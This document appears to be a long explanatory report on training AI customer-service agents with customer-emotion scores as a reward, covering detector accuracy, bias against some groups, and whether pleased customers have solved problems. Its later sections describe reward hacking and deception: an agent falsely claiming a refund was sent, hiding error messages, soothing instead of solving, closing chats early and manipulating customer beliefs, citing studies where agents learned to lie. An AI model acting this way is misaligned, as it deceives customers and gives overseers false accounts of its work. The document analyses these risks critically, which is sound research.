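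Barrett also argues that the usual test makes faces look easier to read than they are. In 95 percent of the studies in one large meta-analysis, participants had to pick an emotion from a short list. People in Western countries chose the expected answer about 85 percent of the time. When researchers let participants answer freely, their answers varied widely, and a scowl could suggest concentration or hunger. An emotion detector also has to choose from a fixed list. If its only outputs are positive, neutral and negative, it cannot report that a customer is confused by the refund form.

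A detector that is inaccurate for individual customers can still supply a useful training reward, provided that its mistakes cancel out, because training averages over thousands of conversations. A routing rule acts on one reading of one customer, so that reading has to be right.

### Voices

Voice matters more than the face in customer service, since many customers phone. Developers have often built and tested voice detectors on recordings of actors. One widely used set, RAVDESS, offers clean, controlled recordings of emotional speech (*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration*, 2026). Actors know which emotion to convey, and usually convey one at a time.

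Emotion is harder to detect in real speech than in acted speech. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) attributes the difficulty to spontaneous speech, background noise, differences between speakers, and some emotions being far more common than others. A detector trained on actors may have had no examples of the flat, tired irritation of a caller explaining a problem for the third time.

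In 2025, the speech conference Interspeech ran a competition to test detectors on natural speech. Entrants had to sort short podcast clips into eight categories: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. They had 84,260 clips for training. The test set contained 3,200 clips, with equal numbers from each category.

The competition scored entries with a measure called macro-F1. For each emotion, the F1 score combines precision, the share of clips labelled with the emotion that really belong there, and recall, the share of clips with that emotion that the detector finds:

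F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, a detector that treated every one of the actors' scowls as anger would have had a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 30 percent, for an F1 score of 37.5 percent. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the emotions, so a system can't do well just by recognising the common ones. Random guessing among eight equally common categories would score about 12.5 percent.

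The organisers' baseline system scored 32.93 percent. *ABHINAYA* (2025), which came fourth, scored 41.81 percent, and a version finished after the deadline scored 44.02 percent. Two of the team's models that used only the sound of the voice scored 33 and 35.34 percent. The full system also used the words, which suggests that some of the gain came from what people said rather than how they said it.

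These scores are well above chance but low for a reward. The test was also easier than customer service, where an agent can't skip customers whose emotions are ambiguous. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) explains that at least five people labelled every clip, and that the organisers left a clip out of the test when those people could not agree on an emotion. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) keeps the disagreement instead. If three listeners in five hear anger and two hear sadness, the detector learns to output those proportions. A reward based on the proportions would at least be smaller when listeners are divided.

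Podcasts also differ from service calls in that the speaker is usually addressing an audience, often through a good microphone, whereas a caller may be on a poor line in a noisy street. Some emotions are also very rare in service calls. Of the 517 turns that Shi and Yu labelled in real calls about bus times, only 10 were positive. A detector that found all 10 but also mislabelled 5 percent of the other 507 as positive would make about 25 such errors, so roughly seven in ten of its positive readings would be wrong. This problem doesn't show up in the competition's test set, because every emotion in it is equally common.

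Hume AI reported that callers' voices helped it classify Lawyer.com's support calls. This does not show that the software correctly identified the callers' feelings, because the test concerned the quality of the calls.

### Written messages

A detector that reads text can use the whole conversation but not tone of voice. Developers usually check such a detector against labels from annotators, people who read the messages and decide what emotion the messages express, without knowing the writers.

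Suppose a detector agrees with annotators on 80 percent of messages, and the annotators agree with the writers on 75 percent. With only two possible labels, the detector could agree with the writers on anywhere from 55 to 95 percent of messages. If its disagreements with the annotators are independent of the annotators' mistakes, the figure is 65 percent. A detector that copied the annotators perfectly would agree with the writers on 75 percent, because it would repeat all the annotators' mistakes.

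The most direct way to test an emotion detector is to ask the people who wrote the text what they felt. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* compares self-reports with facial cues and with dictionaries, which measure emotion from the words people use. In one of its datasets, facial cues of anger, fear and sadness tended to predict people's self-reports less well than their language did. The researchers suggest that people may follow display rules, which are social norms about which feelings to show. People who keep a straight face may be less careful to hide annoyance in their words. In two other datasets, facial cues mostly did not match self-reports, though this may be partly because of the self-report measures used.

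Customer service has its own display rules, which also apply to text. The customer who wrote that the agent had been very kind was following one. Good manners mostly conceal displeasure, so they raise the emotion score. The effect probably also depends on what the agent does, since a warm apology, unlike a request for an order number, calls for a polite answer.

Sarcasm can make customers seem happier than they are. If a customer writes "Wonderful, you've charged me twice", a detector that counts pleasant words may score the message as positive. A language model that processes the whole conversation is more likely to score it correctly, because it can take into account that customers dislike being charged twice. Context helps much less with politeness. A satisfied customer and one who has given up can send identical thank-you messages, and no detector can distinguish them from the text alone.

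Some customers also fake anger to get results. If people discover that furious messages get them a human agent or a refund, calm people have a reason to write them. The detector may then describe the message correctly but be wrong about how the customer feels. Once the company pays, the customer stops pretending, and the emotion score jumps from very negative to positive. An agent rewarded for that change would learn from people who were never angry that concessions work extremely well on angry people.

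Developers can avoid some of the guesswork by training on users' own judgements. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) used 672 conversations in which people talked to an AI assistant about matters such as work problems or distressing situations. Before each conversation, users reported how much empathy they wanted, and afterwards they reported how much they felt they had received. The correlation between perceived empathy and satisfaction was 0.64. Users rated both after the same conversation, so a generally good or bad impression may have influenced both ratings.

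The researchers then trained reward models, which read a conversation and output a score from 0 to 1. One version learned only to predict the users' ratings. For other versions, the researchers also had a language model rewrite the assistant's replies, once to follow the researchers' idea of suitable empathy and once to go against it. They trained the reward model to rank the first rewrite above the original and the second below it. No user had rated the rewritten conversations, so this part of the reward again reflected the judgement of outsiders. The users had also rated the assistant's empathy, not their own emotions. Even so, the method shows that a reward can start from users' reports instead of a detector's output.

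### Random and systematic errors

Whether a detector's errors ruin a reward depends less on their number than on which replies they favour. Suppose the shop's agent can either issue a refund or apologise, and tries each reply with 100 customers. The refund really pleases 70 customers and the apology 50. The reward is +1 for each customer the detector labels as pleased and −1 for each it labels as displeased.

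With a perfect detector, the refund earns an average of (70 − 30) ÷ 100, or 0.40, and the apology earns 0.

A second detector mislabels 20 percent of customers at random, whichever reply they received. Of the 70 customers who were pleased with the refund, it labels 56 correctly, and it also labels 6 of the 30 displeased customers as pleased. The refund therefore gets 62 positive labels and 38 negative ones, for an average of 0.24. The same calculation for the apology still gives 0.

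A third detector makes systematic errors. It is always right about customers who got the refund. But 30 of the 50 customers unhappy with the apology thank the agent anyway, and the detector labels them as pleased. The apology therefore gets 80 positive labels and 20 negative ones.

| Detector | Share of customers mislabelled | Average reward for refund | Average reward for apology |
|---|---|---|---|
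| Perfect | 0% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Random errors | 20% | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Systematic errors | 15% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The random errors shrink the difference between the replies, but the refund still scores higher. The agent learns to offer the refund, though it needs about three times as many conversations to be equally sure of the difference. With the systematic errors, it learns to apologise instead, and more conversations make it more certain that this wrong choice is right.

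The detector that leads the AI to learn the wrong behavior labels 85 percent of cases correctly, compared with 80 percent for the other, so a developer who chose by overall accuracy would pick the worse one. To find the problem, the developer would have to check the labels against customers' own reports and measure the error rate separately for each kind of reply.

Some systematic errors are harmless in training. If a detector scored every customer 0.3 too high whatever the agent did, both averages would rise by 0.3 and the refund would still score higher. An error distorts training when it depends on the agent's behaviour, as the error from politeness does.

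### Who is misread

Detectors can also make more mistakes about some groups of customers than others, and the evidence is clearest for cultural differences. According to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a review that covers the design of artificial faces, people in East Asian cultures are often much less accurate than Westerners at recognising the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust. People in Western societies also commonly associate a broad smile with competence, but in Eastern cultures it may suggest naivety or incompetence. In the meta-analysis that Barrett discusses, people chose the expected answer about 85 percent of the time in Western countries but 72 percent in cultures less similar to the United States, even with a short list of options.

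These figures describe human observers, but a detector trained on one culture's observers learns their conventions. Cultural differences in how strongly people show emotion may matter even more. Cowen and colleagues found that many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries, although people reported similar feelings. A detector that treated a stronger expression as a sign of a stronger feeling would misjudge one of the groups. The size of the difference is uncertain because the Japanese sample had only 61 people, compared with 1,332 who took the survey in English.

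Other groups face different risks. Parkinson's disease and facial paralysis can limit the movements that a face detector relies on, and age and illness can change a voice. A system that transcribes calls may get the words wrong when a caller has an unfamiliar accent, and then infer emotion from words the caller never said. A text detector may classify the ordinary idioms of a dialect as rude. Race can affect the training labels. If annotators see anger more readily in Black faces than in white ones, a detector trained on their labels will reproduce the difference and appear accurate when its developers test it against similar labels. The size of these effects depends on the detector and the customers, so a company has to measure them for its own system.

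A detector might be equally accurate for men and women on average but still overlook anger in women and sadness in men. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) therefore tests gender fairness separately for each of four emotions. It uses speech from American English and Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts, because a detector that treats men and women equally in one population may not do so in another. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* adds noise to recordings at two levels to test how it affects detectors. The speech is about 32 times as powerful as the noise at the milder level and only about 3 times as powerful at the harsher one. Similar tests could show whether a detector works less well for people who have to call from noisy places.

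When a company uses a detector only for reporting, such a bias may mislead managers into concluding that one group of customers is harder to please. If the company uses the same scores as a reward, the bias can change how the agent treats that group.

Suppose a detector scores customers from 0 to 100 and scores one group 20 points too low, perhaps because it classifies their normal way of speaking as annoyed. The AI agent's reward is the detector's final score divided by 100. When the agent works through a billing problem, customers inside and outside that group end up equally content, with a true score of 70. The agent can also pass a customer to a human agent for a flat reward of 0.55.

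For customers whom the detector reads correctly, solving the problem earns 0.70, so the agent learns to help them. For the misread group it earns only 0.50, less than passing them on, so the agent learns to stop serving them. They may then wait in a queue for help that other customers get at once. On the chart, the same error would only have made them look 20 points less happy than they were.

Rewarding the change in score would remove this problem, because the missing 20 points affect the starting and final scores equally. It would not help customers who show their feelings less strongly. Suppose the same amount of relief raises an expressive customer's score by 40 points and a reserved customer's by 10. The agent then receives a reward of 0.40 for helping the first and 0.10 for helping the second. If it serves both with one general style, training will favour whatever suits expressive customers,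 since their reactions make up most of the reward. Reserved customers will get replies that suit other people, such as long expressions of sympathy when they only wanted a refund.

Comparing the scores of several replies to the same customer and dividing by their standard deviation would put the two groups on the same scale. But it would also enlarge the detector's random errors for reserved customers, whose real reactions are harder to tell apart from noise.

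A company can't prevent any of this just by withholding information about customers' backgrounds from the agent. Names, spelling, dialect and choice of language all appear in the conversation, and if any of them predicts a lower reward, training can teach the agent to respond to it.

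## Does a customer who sounds pleased have a solved problem?

Even a perfect emotion detector would measure only how customers feel. Studies of customer service often examine the link between feelings and solved problems indirectly. Some relate emotion to satisfaction, others relate satisfaction to problem resolution, and a few relate emotion to resolution.

Evidence for two of these links does not establish the third. If emotion correlated at 0.5 with satisfaction, and satisfaction at 0.5 with resolution, the correlation between emotion and resolution could still be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Most of the evidence on all three links comes from customers served by human agents.

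### Emotion and satisfaction

Customers who sound happier tend to give higher ratings. Yom-Tov and colleagues analysed 286,671 chats between a telecommunications company and customers who later answered a survey. They divided each chat into ten parts, scored the customer's sentiment in each, and used these scores to predict the rating. The scores explained 28.9 percent of the variation in ratings, roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.54.

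Potteiger found a weaker link between tone and ratings on the fundraising platform, with a correlation of 0.36, or about 13 percent of the variation. He used a single tone label for each conversation, and there was little variation to predict because 2,755 of the 3,911 ratings were a 5. The label was a poor guide to individual customers. About 107 of the 355 customers who gave a 3 or lower had sounded negative, but so had roughly 250 of those who gave a 4 or 5.

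Ashtar and colleagues found that a customer's most positive message and final message helped explain satisfaction beyond the average sentiment of all the customer's messages. The sentiment of the human agent's messages explained some of the remaining variation in satisfaction. The researchers reason that employees know how good their service is, and that this affects how they write. Messages from an AI agent that writes cheerfully whatever happens would not provide this clue.

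Sentiment also predicted satisfaction better when the service had failed than when it had not. This may be because a customer who has her refund can judge the contact by the refund, while one who is still waiting has little to judge by except how the conversation felt. If so, satisfaction ratings are a poor safeguard against placating customers, because the ratings depend most on mood when the problem remains unsolved.

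All three studies compared different customers with each other. They show that happier customers give better ratings on average, but not whether the same customer would have given a better rating in a better mood.

### Satisfaction and resolution

An experiment at the Chinese online shopping company Alibaba shows that ratings can change a good deal without a clear change in resolution. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 680,676 chats from August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 human agents to supervise an AI service agent. The AI handled standardised problems, and the human agents handled the rest. The other 345 handled all their chats without the AI.

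Customers could rate each chat from 1 to 5. To estimate whether the problem was solved, the researchers checked whether the customer contacted the company about the same issue within seven days. Customers did so after 43 percent of chats.

In chats simple enough for the AI, ratings were 0.41 points lower in the group that used it, but the rate of repeat contacts did not clearly differ. A manager who judged resolution by ratings would have concluded that the AI was solving far fewer problems. In chats the AI could not take, the supervising agents received ratings 0.09 points higher than the other agents, again with no clear change in repeat contacts.

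The researchers also split the AI's chats by whether a human agent took over and why. They compared each chat with a similar one that a human agent had handled from the start.

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Difference in rating | Difference in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
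| Software detected a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | −0.52 | −3.2 percentage points |
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −0.86 | No clear difference |

When the AI finished alone, customers were much less satisfied but no more likely to contact the company again. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to how the AI communicated. When supervisors stepped in unprompted, ratings were lower, but weak evidence suggests that repeat contacts were rarer.

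Repeat contacts are an imperfect measure of whether a problem was solved, since some customers give up. Customers also rated only 17 percent of the chats. The experiment randomised human agents, so it shows how average satisfaction and resolution changed, but not how closely the two are related for an individual customer.

### Emotion and resolution

Customers in the telecommunications study also answered the survey question "Was your service need resolved in this interaction?" Sentiment explained 26.1 percent of the variation in their answers, nearly as much as for satisfaction. Customers who answered yes started out negative, like the others, but their sentiment rose more steeply and ended higher. Sentiment at the end of the chat was much more informative than sentiment at the beginning. In the statistical model, the last two of the chat's ten parts had weights of 0.83 and 0.97, compared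 with 0.27 and 0.07 for the first two.

With these scores, the model classified 77.4 percent of the answers correctly. How good that is depends on how many customers said yes. If 75 percent did, a program that always guessed yes would be right almost as often.

This is the most direct evidence that emotion tracks resolution, but it may overstate the link for two reasons. Customers judged for themselves, soon after the chat, whether their problem was solved, and a customer in a good mood may be more likely to say yes. The sentiment software also counted words that describe the problem itself. "Error", "unable" and "incorrect" lowered the score, while "works", "fine" and "correct" raised it. A customer who writes "it works now" therefore raises the score by reporting a solved problem, even if she isn't pleased.

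Differences between problems can also create a link between pleased customers and solved problems across all contacts. Suppose a company handles 100 password resets and 100 billing disputes. Resets are easy, so it solves 90 of them, and 90 of the 100 customers are pleased. Disputes are hard, so it solves 40, and 40 of the 100 customers are pleased. Suppose that, within each type, pleased customers are no more likely than displeased ones to have a solved problem.

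Of the 130 pleased customers, 97 (75 percent) have a solved problem, 81 with resets and 16 with disputes. Of the 70 displeased customers, 33 (47 percent) do, 9 with resets and 24 with disputes. Among customers with the same type of problem, emotion does not predict whether the problem is solved, although it appears to when the two types are combined. Making customers with disputes happier would not settle more disputes.

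To rule this out, researchers could compare solved and unsolved contacts of the same type, preferably from the same customer. Yom-Tov and colleagues tracked how each customer's sentiment changed during a chat, but they compared customers whose problems were solved with other customers whose problems were not.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied what happened when a business software company gave its human customer service agents an AI tool that suggested replies during chats. They had data on 5,172 agents and about 3 million chats. Because agents got the tool at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it.

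Customer sentiment rose by 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, a large improvement of half a standard deviation. Agents also solved 15 percent more problems per hour. Based on these two results alone, happier customers and solved problems seem to go together.

But most of the extra solutions came from speed. Agents finished a chat 3.7 minutes sooner on average and handled more chats at once. The share of chats in which they solved the problem rose only 1.3 percentage points, from 82 percent, which could have been due to chance. Satisfaction, measured by how many surveyed customers would recommend the agent, hardly changed.

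The contrast between customer sentiment and solved problems is clearest among the most skilled agents. Sentiment improved for agents at every skill level, though least for the most skilled. The share of problems those agents solved fell slightly, as did their satisfaction scores.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly averages for each agent, so the customers who sounded happier may not have been the ones whose problems went unsolved. An alternative analysis, based on when an agent's team first received the tool, found a larger and statistically significant rise in the resolution rate. Still, the main results show that a company can improve its customers' mood considerably with little change in satisfaction or the share of problems it solves. The developers had trained the tool to favour replies that express empathy, which may partly explain this result.

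### Solving and soothing

*Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness* (Marinova, Singh and Singh, 2018) suggests that sympathy often improves customers' mood less than one might expect. If sympathetic words reliably made customers happier, emotion would be a poor guide to whether anyone was working on the problem.

The researchers used 102 encounters from *Airline*, a television series that filmed easyJet and Southwest staff dealing with passengers' problems at airports. They divided the encounters into 373 segments and counted two kinds of words staff used. They classed words such as "investigate", "send" and "because" as solving work, and words such as "sorry", "appreciate" and "calm" as relational work, meaning attempts to show compassion or be agreeable.

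Coders then watched the passengers with the sound off and used their faces, posture and gestures to judge how satisfied they were. The researchers call this customer satisfaction, but it is closer to displayed emotion.

Early in an encounter, solving work had no clear effect on how satisfied passengers looked, unless staff did little relational work. Its effect grew as the encounter went on. In the final segment, the effect was 0.64 when staff did an average amount of relational work and 1.54 when they did very little, but there was no clear effect when they did a great deal. Friendly gestures and smiles from staff weakened the effect of solving work in the same way.

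This study comes closer than the chat studies to tracking how each customer's feelings change, because the researchers measured each passenger several times and accounted for how satisfied the passenger had looked in the previous segment. But 102 encounters is a small sample, and staff can work on a problem without solving it, for example by spending ten minutes searching for a seat on a full flight.

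Marinova and colleagues then ran an experiment with 568 people who had flown in the previous two years. Each person listened to a recording of a conversation about lost baggage or a missed flight and rated how satisfied they would be as the customer. The recordings varied in how much solving and relational work the airline employee did, but the customer always got the same outcome.

Doing more to solve the problem clearly raised satisfaction when the employee did little relational work. When the employee did a lot of relational work, the gain was about half as large for the missed flight and no longer statistically clear for the lost baggage. More relational work had no clear effect on satisfaction when the employee did little to solve the problem, and it lowered satisfaction when the employee did a lot to solve it.

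These results support using customer emotion to measure service. If they held for AI service agents, an agent that repeatedly apologised would get a lower emotion score than one that went ahead with the refund.

These findings may not hold in chat, however. A passenger at an airport counter can see whether the employee is typing, phoning a colleague or printing a new boarding pass, while a customer in a chat has only the agent's word that somebody is looking into the double charge. Talk that sounds like problem solving might also please customers without solving the problem, since people in the experiment preferred the more active employee even though the outcome was the same.

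### Where feeling and resolution come apart

An unwelcome answer can be good service, as when the agent refuses a refund because the customer's second charge is a temporary hold. The agent can soften the disappointment by, for example, checking when the bank will release the hold and explaining what to do if the money has not appeared by then. Marinova and colleagues conclude that customers value this kind of effort even when the outcome disappoints them, but a false promise of an immediate refund might please this customer more.

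An untested promise creates the opposite error. Suppose an agent tells a customer that her $80 will arrive within five working days. She is relieved, gives the agent five stars, and reports on the survey that her need was resolved. Her relief and her answers are sincere, but her problem will be solved only if the money arrives.

Companies can build this error into their own quality checks. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes criteria for judging calls. An evaluator decides whether the agent resolved the issue by checking that the agent provided a resolution or full clarification by the end of the call, and that the customer acknowledged it with a word such as "okay" or "thanks". The criteria class this as an objective question. A call could meet both conditions if the customer says "okay" to a promised refund that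 never arrives.

Waiting a week helps only if the agent promised a result within that week. Alibaba's seven-day window would include a customer who came back on the sixth day to ask about her missing refund. If the agent had told her to allow ten days, she would have no reason to ask until after the window had closed.

A customer can be unhappy even after the company solves her problem if getting it solved took too much effort. She may have had to explain a double charge to three people and upload the same bank statement twice before she got her money back. In one of Potteiger's cases, a customer gave a rating of 1, wrote, "This is too convoluted," and asked why refunds couldn't be made from the transactions page. The complaint was about the process, but Potteiger says the refund would not go through, so the case isn't a pure example of a customer unhappy with a solved problem.

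Some of the effort customers make is necessary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best human agents often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis. This takes longer at first but makes them less likely to spend time on the wrong problem. A customer may be irritated even by the question that reveals the fault.

In 43,704 of Potteiger's 70,450 conversations, the language model classified the customer as satisfied but as having reported a specific problem. Those who left a rating gave an average of 4.65, slightly higher than the 4.57 from satisfied customers who had reported no problem. The company could have fixed many of the reported problems, such as donors adding a tip by accident, for everyone, but customers' good moods would give it little reason to do so.

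### The case for emotion

Frustration can still reveal failures that don't appear in any database. A company's system may correctly show that it sent a password-reset email, while a customer who is locked out writes for the third time that nothing has arrived. Her growing annoyance may be the first sign the company gets that its emails are going to spam folders.

The Alibaba experiment gives some evidence that detected emotion can identify chats more likely to leave a problem unsolved. When the software detected frustration or doubt, the rate of repeat contacts was 6 percentage points higher than in similar chats handled by human agents. Repeat contacts did not clearly rise in any other group.

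Frustration did not identify the customers who came back very precisely. If the similar chats had the overall repeat rate of 43 percent, the rate among frustrated customers would have been about 49 percent, so about half of them would not have come back. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers selected one set of chats for frustration that arose during the chat, while the other set included both calm and frustrated customers.

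The frustration may also have contributed to the failure. Human agents who took over these chats sent fewer messages and did less to look for information or offer solutions than agents who took over chats for other reasons, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents saw little chance of rescuing the conversation and so made less effort. If so, some customers had to come back partly because their anger had discouraged the agent.

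Either explanation is a reason to detect the emotion early. The software usually detected frustration late in the chat, after it had built up. Supervisors who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, and their customers were less dissatisfied.

Customers' emotions also matter apart from whether their problems are solved. Customers want to be treated with patience and respect, and an agent that solves a problem while making someone feel stupid has not served her well. This may explain the low ratings for chats that Alibaba's AI finished alone, since those customers came back no more often than others. A measure based only on repeat contacts would not have captured their dissatisfaction.

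Human agents benefit from calmer customers too. At the software company, customers often swore at agents or typed in capital letters. After the company introduced the AI tool, customers' messages became friendlier, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter.

A customer's emotion is most useful when it conflicts with the company's records. If the payment system shows that the shop refunded $80 but the customer is still angry, someone should check where the money went. It may have gone to a card she cancelled last month.

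## Why might an agent learn to soothe instead of solve?

Customers who are pleased are more likely to have had their problems solved, at least when human agents serve them. This may no longer hold once an AI is trained on emotion scores, because the training reinforces replies that please customers, including some that don't solve their problems.

### Two replies to the double charge

The shop's agent could answer the customer with the double charge in two ways. Reply A tells her that the refund is on its way, but the agent does nothing. Reply B opens a claim and explains that she will have to wait five days. With invented numbers, the replies compare as follows:

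| Reply | Expected sentiment of her next message | Chance of resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Your refund is on its way" | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| B: Opens a claim, explains the wait | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the reward is sentiment alone, A earns eight times as much as B. Each time the agent shifts 10 percent of its replies from B to A, average sentiment rises by 0.07 and the share of solved problems falls by 8.5 percentage points.

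A perfect emotion detector would also score A higher, because the customer believes her money is coming and really is pleased at that moment.

The obvious repair is to add resolution to the reward, with a weight w:

reward = sentiment + w × resolution

Reply A then earns 0.8 + 0.05w on average and B earns 0.1 + 0.9w. B earns more only if 0.85w is greater than 0.7, so w must exceed about 0.82. At a weight of 0.5, A still earns 0.825 to B's 0.55, so an agent can learn to make empty promises even when its reward includes resolution.

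The repair also depends on how the company measures resolution. If it asks customers at the end of the chat, perhaps 90 percent of those who got reply A would say their problem was solved, compared with 50 percent of those who got B. A would then score higher than B at any positive weight.

### A correlation that breaks

Human agents rarely give reply A, since they know it is untrue and may be held responsible for it, but they sometimes give poor replies that annoy people. Suppose reply C tells the customer to email another department, and has a sentiment of −0.5 and a 20 percent chance of resolution. If agents gave reply A 2 percent of the time, B 60 percent and C 38 percent, the correlation between a reply's expected sentiment and its chance of resolution would be about 0.79.

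An agent that learned to give only reply A would raise average sentiment from the staff's −0.11 to 0.8, but it would solve 5 percent of the problems, compared with the staff's 62 percent. Yet anyone who studied those transcripts would think sentiment an excellent proxy for solving problems.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, the ordinary behaviour for which the proxy and the true goal are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to worse results on the true goal than the base policy achieved, as in the fall from 62 to 5 percent. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes under typical human driving. But when the researchers trained a few autonomous cars to raise average speed, commuters ended up worse off.

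An earlier definition is stricter. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a goal hackable if they rank any two ways of behaving in opposite orders:

proxy(A) > proxy(B), but goal(A) < goal(B)

Replies A and B meet this condition. The researchers prove that if an agent can mix its actions in any proportions, a proxy is safe only in trivial cases, such as when it ranks all behaviour exactly as the goal does. But their definition counts a proxy as unsafe if any harmful improvement exists, even though training might never find it.

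### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in data tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The highest-scoring replies are partly good and partly lucky. If half the variation in scores is noise, a reply that scores 0.4 above average is typically only 0.2 better than average. The agent still improves, but by less than its scores do.

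Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches unusual cases where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. In ordinary chats, a somewhat happier customer may be more likely to have her refund, but the happiest customers may be those to whom an agent promised something the shop never gives. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

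Causal Goodhart explains reply A best. Solving a problem usually makes the customer happier, but making her happier some other way doesn't solve the problem. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which doesn't teach them anything. Something similar can happen when the measure and the goal share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both long and good. A reward model may therefore learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

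In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other aims exploits the measure, as when customers fake anger to get refunds. An AI agent that deliberately manipulated its score would be another case, but an agent can learn reply A without any such plan if it tries the reply by chance and gets a higher score.

The damage depends on how large the rare, extreme errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the strong form is more likely when the gap between measure and goal has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not negligible. Further training wastes effort on pleasing customers if the agent's misleading replies are only slightly too pleasing, but it makes the service worse if a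 few replies please customers enormously without helping them.

### Acting on the source of the reward

An agent rewarded for a customer's mood can change that mood through what it tells her, without solving her problem. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *REALab* with an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. They argue that the assistant can influence any feedback the user gives, so it may earn more reward by changing the user than by serving her.

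*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for such incentives. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Making a customer believe that her refund is coming meets both conditions, because the agent can cause that belief and the belief improves the emotion it is rewarded for. The test identifies what an agent has an incentive to do, but not whether a given agent can learn to do it.

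Beliefs and feelings can also change the standard by which people judge the service. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant finds that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her bad habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified had she known at the start what would happen. A service agent could similarly lower a customer's expectations by warning that the shop usually rejects such claims, so that an ordinary refund would delight them.

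Customers most easily form false beliefs about things they can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from people who see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent installs software and can hide the error message when an installation fails. If the person isn't suspicious enough of a missing message, the agent learns to hide errors. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, if such feedback leads an agent away from the best behaviour, the agent must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, people overestimate the agent's performance more than they would with the best behaviour. In overjustification, the agent sacrifices real performance to make its work look better. A service agent might do this by describing every step of a claim at length instead of finishing it.

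Reply A's score therefore depends on how much the customer trusts the promise. Suppose her sentiment rises linearly from −1, when she is certain that the refund is not coming, to +1, when she is certain that it is. A's score of 0.8 then means that she is 90 percent confident in the promise. Her confidence would have to fall below 55 percent before A scored less than B's 0.1. Customers who knew exactly how the agent behaved could adjust for its empty promises, but few people dispute charges often enough to learn how often a shop keeps its promises.

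### Predicted shortcuts

The theory predicts five shortcuts for a service agent trained on emotion scores:

- Reassurance: the agent apologises, sympathises and thanks the customer for her patience, but does not work on the problem.
- False assurance: the agent says that it has opened a claim or sent a refund when it has not, much as a booking assistant learned to lie about failed bookings when Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained it on simulated users' approval.
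- Needless concessions: the agent offers a voucher or an unjustified refund because people like receiving money.
- Early closure: the agent ends the chat at the first thank-you, before the customer can find out that anything is wrong.
- Avoidance of bad news: the agent leaves out the five-day wait, or changes the subject when the honest answer is no.

The way the reward is calculated affects which of these behaviors increase it. An agent earns more reward by closing the conversation early when only the final score counts, but not when positive scores add up over the conversation, as in Shi and Yu's formula.

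Language models may be prone to needless concessions even without this training, and an emotion reward could strengthen that tendency. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as service agents on simulated complaints about airlines, hotels, shops and other services. The agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. Larger offers did not reliably come with better service. Qwen3-32B offered 40 percent more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but handled complaints less well, according to the language model that judged the conversations. The agents did much better when the researchers gave them all the customer's information at the start, which suggests that they had partly been using compensation as a substitute for asking questions.

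Gao and colleagues use the term "false success" for a resolution that an agent reaches through unnecessary compensation or a drawn-out conversation. Their training program increases the penalty for compensation when spending goes over budget and reduces it when spending falls. This can limit concessions, but the penalty would not apply to reply A, which offers no compensation.

### When the argument fails

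Soothing is sometimes what the person needs. A passenger whose flight is delayed by fog may need only patience and clear information, and someone who seeks emotional support wants comfort. In these cases, improving the person's mood is what the reward is meant to encourage. Even so, *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training agents for emotional support, warns that its reward can make an agent more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

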